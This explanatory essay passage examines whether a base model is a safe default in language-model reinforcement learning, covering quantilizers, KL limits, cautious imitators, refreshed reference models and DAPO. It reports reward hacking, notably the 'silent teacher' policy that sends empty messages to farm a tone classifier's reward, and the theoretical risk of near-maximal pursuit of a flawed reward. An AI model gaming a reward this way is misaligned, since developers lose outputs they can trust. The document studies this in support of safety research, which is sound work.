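The best theoretical argument for the base model as a default comes from quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top 10%. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser when the base distribution reflects what people tend to do.

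Quantilizers come with a bound on harm. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

Picking from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so it multiplies the average harm by at most 1/q, even if the designers don't know what the harm is. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and at q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

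Here are three quantilizers in the invented example:

| Ranked by | q | Answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 0.4 | B 75%, C 25% | 1.03 |
| Preference score | 0.1 | C 100% | 0.50 |
| Combined reward at λ = 1 | 0.4 | D 75%, A 25% | 0.25 |

The first quantilizer does better than any of the optimal policies calculated earlier for the preference score with a KL penalty. The second selects too strongly and picks only the padded answer. The third does badly even though it stays within its guaranteed bound. The base model gives the wrong answer D 30% of the time, so the bound allows the quantilizer to give D up to 75% of the time, and it gives D exactly that often.

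*when to use quantilization* says the method assumes that designers may forget some possible failures when they write a reward but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. In the invented example, the preference score satisfies this assumption because it ranks the common error D last. The length penalty at λ = 1 reverses that ranking. A default drawn from ordinary behaviour protects against strange failures, but much less against ordinary ones that the reward encourages.

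MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and do poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of three turns separately at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing all three turns together would limit the increase to a factor of 10, but the agent would then have to rank whole sequences.

### What if the base model only imitates trusted people?

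In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on a KL limit. They distinguish the people whose behaviour designers trust from a base model that has learned to predict those people. Training on human data keeps the base model close to the people, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy close to the base model. The policy can still be far from the people, because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, can be large between two distributions that are both close to a third.

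Suppose the people never take some action, but the base model gives it a 1% chance because it is uncertain. The people's divergence from the base model is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the base model has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that fits the data can be extended with an instruction to start maximising the reward after some event. If that event has never happened, the extended program has made the same predictions as the original, so the imitator gives it less weight only because it is longer.

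If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the imitator gives switching to the new behaviour a probability of about one in a million. A policy that is certain to switch diverges from the imitator by about 14 nats in total, however long the new behaviour lasts. A developer who allows 14 nats over the agent's lifetime therefore permits near-maximal pursuit of a flawed reward, even if the imitated people would never behave that way. More data helps very slowly. Simple events that have never happened become rarer as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

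Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. It served as the base model and also played a student in a conversation. The policy under training played the teacher and earned reward when a small classifier judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The researchers found a fixed penalty per token difficult to tune, so they built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy.

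With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and empty messages leave room for more replies. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, which made further ones likely, so they used little of the rest. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

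A limit of 10 nats on total divergence from the base model would let a policy always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly answer with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. Longer conversations under the same total limit had at least as large a share of empty messages. A small divergence per token gives little assurance against this kind of exploit if the total divergence is large.

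The experiment supports only part of the theory. The policy did exploit a simple behaviour that the base model couldn't rule out. But the silent teacher did not seize control of its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't confirmed in practice that near-optimal behaviour tends to be simple. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody can build. The theorem is a reason for caution about large KL budgets, but it doesn't estimate how often current models fail this way.

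### Capping each probability

A defender of the default can reply that the theorem counts against a loose limit on average divergence, not against staying near the base model. A quantilizer limits how many times more likely any behaviour can become than it was under the base model. With a KL limit of 2 nats, a policy can raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 18%. A quantilizer with q = 0.135 also moves at most 2 nats from the base model, but it can raise the same behaviour to only about 7 in a million. The limit is still relative to the base model and not to the people it imitates, so a quantilizer can multiply errors in the imitation. It also limits rare but excellent answers just as much as harmful ones.

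Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the people being imitated and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. If three models give an action 20%, 10% and 0%, the cautious imitator gives it 0%. As long as the set contains the true model of the people, the cautious imitator never overestimates how likely they are to take an action, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people themselves.

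The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. In theory, requests for help become rarer over time, but no practical version exists for language models. The researchers suggest approximating the set with an ensemble of models but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might miss a plausible model. The method could also limit a system capable of better-than-human work.

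### Which model is the base?

These arguments apply differently to different base models. The silent-teacher experiment used a pretrained Mixtral model, which only predicts text. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* takes the model fine-tuned on example answers as the reference policy, which is the usual choice when a learned preference score supplies the reward. Lamparth and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Llama model.

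A pretrained model is closer to the imitator in the theorem than an instruction-tuned model is, but it reproduces errors and bad advice from its training text, so staying close to it only weakly guarantees quality. An instruction-tuned model usually gives better answers, but its earlier training may have rewarded length or flattery. If so, a KL penalty helps preserve those habits, and a floor at the model's average length allows existing padding.

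Lamparth and colleagues' advice to test a length correction on at least two base models also applies to a default. If a rule protects quality with one base model but not another, the developer has learned more about those models than about the rule.

### Replacing the base model during training

Developers can also periodically replace the base model with the current policy as the reference, as *DeepSeekMath* does in its iterative version of GRPO. This stops penalizing the policy for improvements it has already made, but it also lets the policy drift further from where it started.

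For the exact optimum, the effect is easy to calculate. One round multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(R/β), and a second round with a refreshed base model multiplies it by the same factor again. Two rounds at β = 0.5 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.25. In the invented example, the true reward develops as follows:

| Reward | Original base | After one round | After two rounds |
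|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| λ = 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

With no length penalty, the first round improves the model and the second cancels the improvement. Each round stays within the intended distance of its own reference model, so a developer who monitors only the current round's KL divergence would see nothing unusual.

Refreshing a floor has the opposite effect. If no round may lower any component, the minimum cannot fall, so the final policy still meets the original floor. This protects only the measured components, and it can make later rounds harder because a chance improvement on one component becomes a requirement. Checking quality independently before each replacement would address the drift in both cases.

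### Training without a KL penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used KL regularisation to a base model. Some training for mathematical reasoning has since dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary.

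DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, from nearly 0% to 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while ordinary GRPO reached 30%. The paper credits the difference to other changes, such as skipping prompts on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and doesn't report the separate effect of removing the KL penalty. The result therefore shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. A floor set at the base model's accuracy would also have offered little protection here, because that accuracy was near 0%.

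Whether the base model is a safe default depends partly on the reward. DAPO gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and it uses this rule partly because learned reward models are prone to hacking. A length penalty begins at 16,384 tokens and reaches a full point at 20,480. A correct answer with the full penalty still scores 0, so the length term can't make a short wrong answer score higher than a long correct one.

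Later work has kept DAPO's approach. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models on very long outputs, also removes the KL term. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes divergence from the initial model as acceptable in reasoning training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses DAPO as its baseline and also drops the length penalty, so it rewards only correctness. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without KL regularisation may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

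DAPO still clips each update, which stabilises individual steps but provides no lasting default, because the limit is relative to the policy that produced the latest batch of answers rather than the base model. The incentive to make a token more likely stops once its probability is 28% higher than it was under that policy. Even if this limit held exactly, a token could go from 1% to near certainty in 19 rounds.

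A reliable check on the final answer can replace much of the protection the base model would give, at least for correctness. It doesn't cover properties outside the reward, such as whether people can follow the reasoning. A learned preference score offers even less protection. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, training without a penalty led to collapse. A developer who drops the KL penalty can still use the base model as a floor by comparing the trained model with it on accuracy, length and readability.
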